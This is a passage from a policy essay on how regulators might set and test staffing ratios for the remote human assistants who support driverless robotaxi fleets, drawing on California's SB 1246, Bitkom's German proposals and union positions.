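A standard has to cover emergencies explicitly, because performance in ordinary hours is a poor guide to them. Koopman wants companies to be able to bring in extra remote staff quickly after a power cut or an earthquake. He adds that the surge in requests for help may be bigger when cars are designed to ask more cautiously, at the first sign of doubt. A company with such cars therefore needs a larger reserve of staff, and a regulator should not let it reduce that need by making the cars less cautious.

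Federal rules may eventually take this approach. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation plans to begin work on performance standards for automated driving systems. A bill in Congress would also require minimum standards for how the vehicles support emergency crews, though it is unlikely to advance this session.

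### A duty to disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the public cannot judge the companies' safety claims without knowing how often humans help the cars. His office also calls for "clear safety benchmarks" before the companies expand further, and for stricter standards where no safety driver is on board, but its report does not propose an oversight ratio.

Disclosure costs little and leaves staffing to the company. Cities, insurers and researchers could compare operators, and a company whose cars needed more help each month would have to explain why. The companies reply that the figures are trade secrets. A regulator could meet much of that concern by keeping the detailed logs confidential and publishing a summary for each company a few months later. SB 1246 already requires quarterly summaries for each manufacturer of matters such as crashes, obstructions and technicians' response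 times, but not of how often cars request remote help.

Stopping companies from gaming the definitions is harder. Cortese's original bill would have made public the number of incidents in which remote assistants exercised "control". The companies maintain that their assistants only advise and could therefore have reported no such incidents.

California's older "disengagement" reports were flawed in a different way because they also counted routine and precautionary takeovers. The state's DMV abolished the reports in 2026 because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure.

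Companies must also report "immobilizations", which the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes as stops in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. Of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo's cars made during San Francisco's power cut, at most 64 would have counted. A car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes while it waits for advice, then drives away, would not count.

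A better definition would count the requests that humans answered, the minutes they spent answering them and the time each car was stopped in a traffic lane. Every company would have to use the same definition.

### Liability alone

A legislature could set no rule for supervision and rely on damages instead. Operators know far more than regulators about how often their cars need help, and having to pay for harm gives them a reason to use that knowledge. But damages come only after somebody is hurt, and an operator that pays for only part of the harm will assign too many cars to each supervisor.

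Fines can fill some of that gap, but the incentive is modest. Under SB 1246, a city can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an emergency operation, though only if the blockage lasts more than 30 minutes. If 20 cars each incurred the maximum fine in one evening, the $200,000 total would pay for one extra assistant on duty around the clock for about nine months.

Bitkom, a German association of more than 2,300 digital companies, wants to put more responsibility on the operator. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that the fleet operator should be the main party responsible for operations, because it controls where the cars run, who monitors them and how they are maintained.

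Bitkom also wants German law to let a legal entity serve as the technical supervisor, as a company does under Britain's no-user-in-charge model. The supervisor must now be an individual with formal qualifications for the whole role, many of which Bitkom considers irrelevant to particular tasks. Under its proposal, people would still do the work on the entity's behalf, but they could divide it, with one employee advising cars while another talked to passengers. Bitkom expects this to make large fleets easier to run.

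The risk is that no particular person has to act when a car stops. Bitkom answers that making the operator clearly liable prevents responsibility from becoming diffuse. This is convincing for compensation, since a company can pay more than an employee can, but less so for staffing, because a company with one person on duty would still be a valid supervisor. A maximum waiting time would make the proposal safer. Bitkom itself recommends California's rules for communicating with emergency crews as a model for Germany.

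### Which arguments are about jobs?

We can separate safety arguments from arguments about jobs by asking whether each would still matter if every car got a quick and correct answer. Blocked ambulances would no longer be a concern, but drivers could still lose income.

Unions make arguments about both safety and jobs. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which sponsored SB 1246, cited the San Francisco power cut and the delays it caused to emergency crews. It also argued that the new remote jobs should be in the United States because the cars replace American drivers. The Teamsters supported the bill too. They had earlier cited both jobs and safety when they proposed keeping a person in every heavy truck.

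The union Unite wants control centres to stay in Britain. Another British union, the GMB, argues only about work. Its 2026 congress called for laws to protect taxi and private hire drivers from losing jobs and earnings, according to Fraser (2026), in *Driverless taxis could cost 300,000 drivers their jobs*.

A rule on where remote staff work does more for local employment than for safety. The safety concerns include latency and knowledge of local road rules, but the extra latency from overseas is small, and a company can test an agent's knowledge of Californian traffic law anywhere. SB 1246 now requires remote drivers to be in the United States, but the summary of the law has no such requirement for remote assistants.

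Another clause of the bill shows how the aims can conflict. It allowed a company to hire outside technicians only from a firm that employed at least 50 of them. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) called this requirement seemingly arbitrary for safety purposes, because a small towing firm nearby might reach a stranded car sooner, but acknowledged that it could create local work.

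A low ratio would also create jobs. At 4.2 workers per post, a 5:1 limit on a fleet of 3,000 vehicles would add about 2,200 jobs compared with Waymo's staffing in February. Protecting employment is a legitimate aim, but legislators should weigh it openly against the higher fares and other ways to help drivers. They should scrutinize the companies' arguments just as closely, because a rule that leaves staffing to the companies also saves them money.

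### A test for a proposed ratio

A regulator could combine these approaches by letting each operator propose a ratio and approving it only if the service passed the five checks below. The thresholds are illustrative, and the example is again the fleet of 3,000 cars with 57 people on duty, a ratio of 53:1.

1. **Request rate.** The operator hands over its log of requests for the busiest hours of the past three months, including how long humans spent on each. The regulator calculates the offered load, which here is 50. A team of 57 is large enough to keep up, but its members are busy 88 per cent of the time. Since performance tends to suffer above 70 per cent, the operator must add staff or show that its error rate doesn't rise in busy hours. The regulator also reviews a sample of drives for moments when a car should have asked for help and didn't.

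2. **Answer time.** In every hour, a human must start work on at least 99 per cent of requests within 30 seconds. The operator reports the longest wait and the time to a finished answer as well, so that staff can't meet the target by opening a request and leaving it. In ordinary conditions the example fleet passes, with 0.7 per cent of requests starting late.

3. **Surge drill.** Without warning, the regulator sends the operations centre dummy requests at five times the normal rate for an hour, while a separate team looks after the real cars. No simulated car may block a lane for more than five minutes, and staff must still answer the emergency line within 30 seconds. The example fleet fails badly, because its cars would end up waiting about 40 minutes. The operator could call in more people, safely reduce the requests or take cars off the road. If it relied only on the last of these, it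 would have to withdraw more than three-quarters of the fleet.

4. **Error audit.** A second trained person answers a random sample of past requests without seeing the first answer, and an expert settles any disagreement. If 3,000 checks find no mistakes, the regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. At a minute each, the checks take 50 hours of work. Even one mistake per 1,000 would mean 72 wrong answers a day in this fleet, so the audit should include extra cases that involve school buses, traffic lights and people directing traffic. The regulator should also feed deliberately bad advice to the software in simulation, to test the companies' claim that their cars would reject it.

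5. **No human available.** On a closed course, the regulator cuts the link to several cars at once and leaves their requests unanswered. Each car must get out of the traffic lane if there is room, and an emergency worker must be able to move it without remote help. If the cars can only stop where they are, the regulator should keep them off fast roads, whatever the ratio.

Approval would cover only the fleet, area and software that the regulator had tested. The operator would repeat the surge drill whenever its fleet grew by 25%, and the regulator could lower the permitted ratio if the results got worse.
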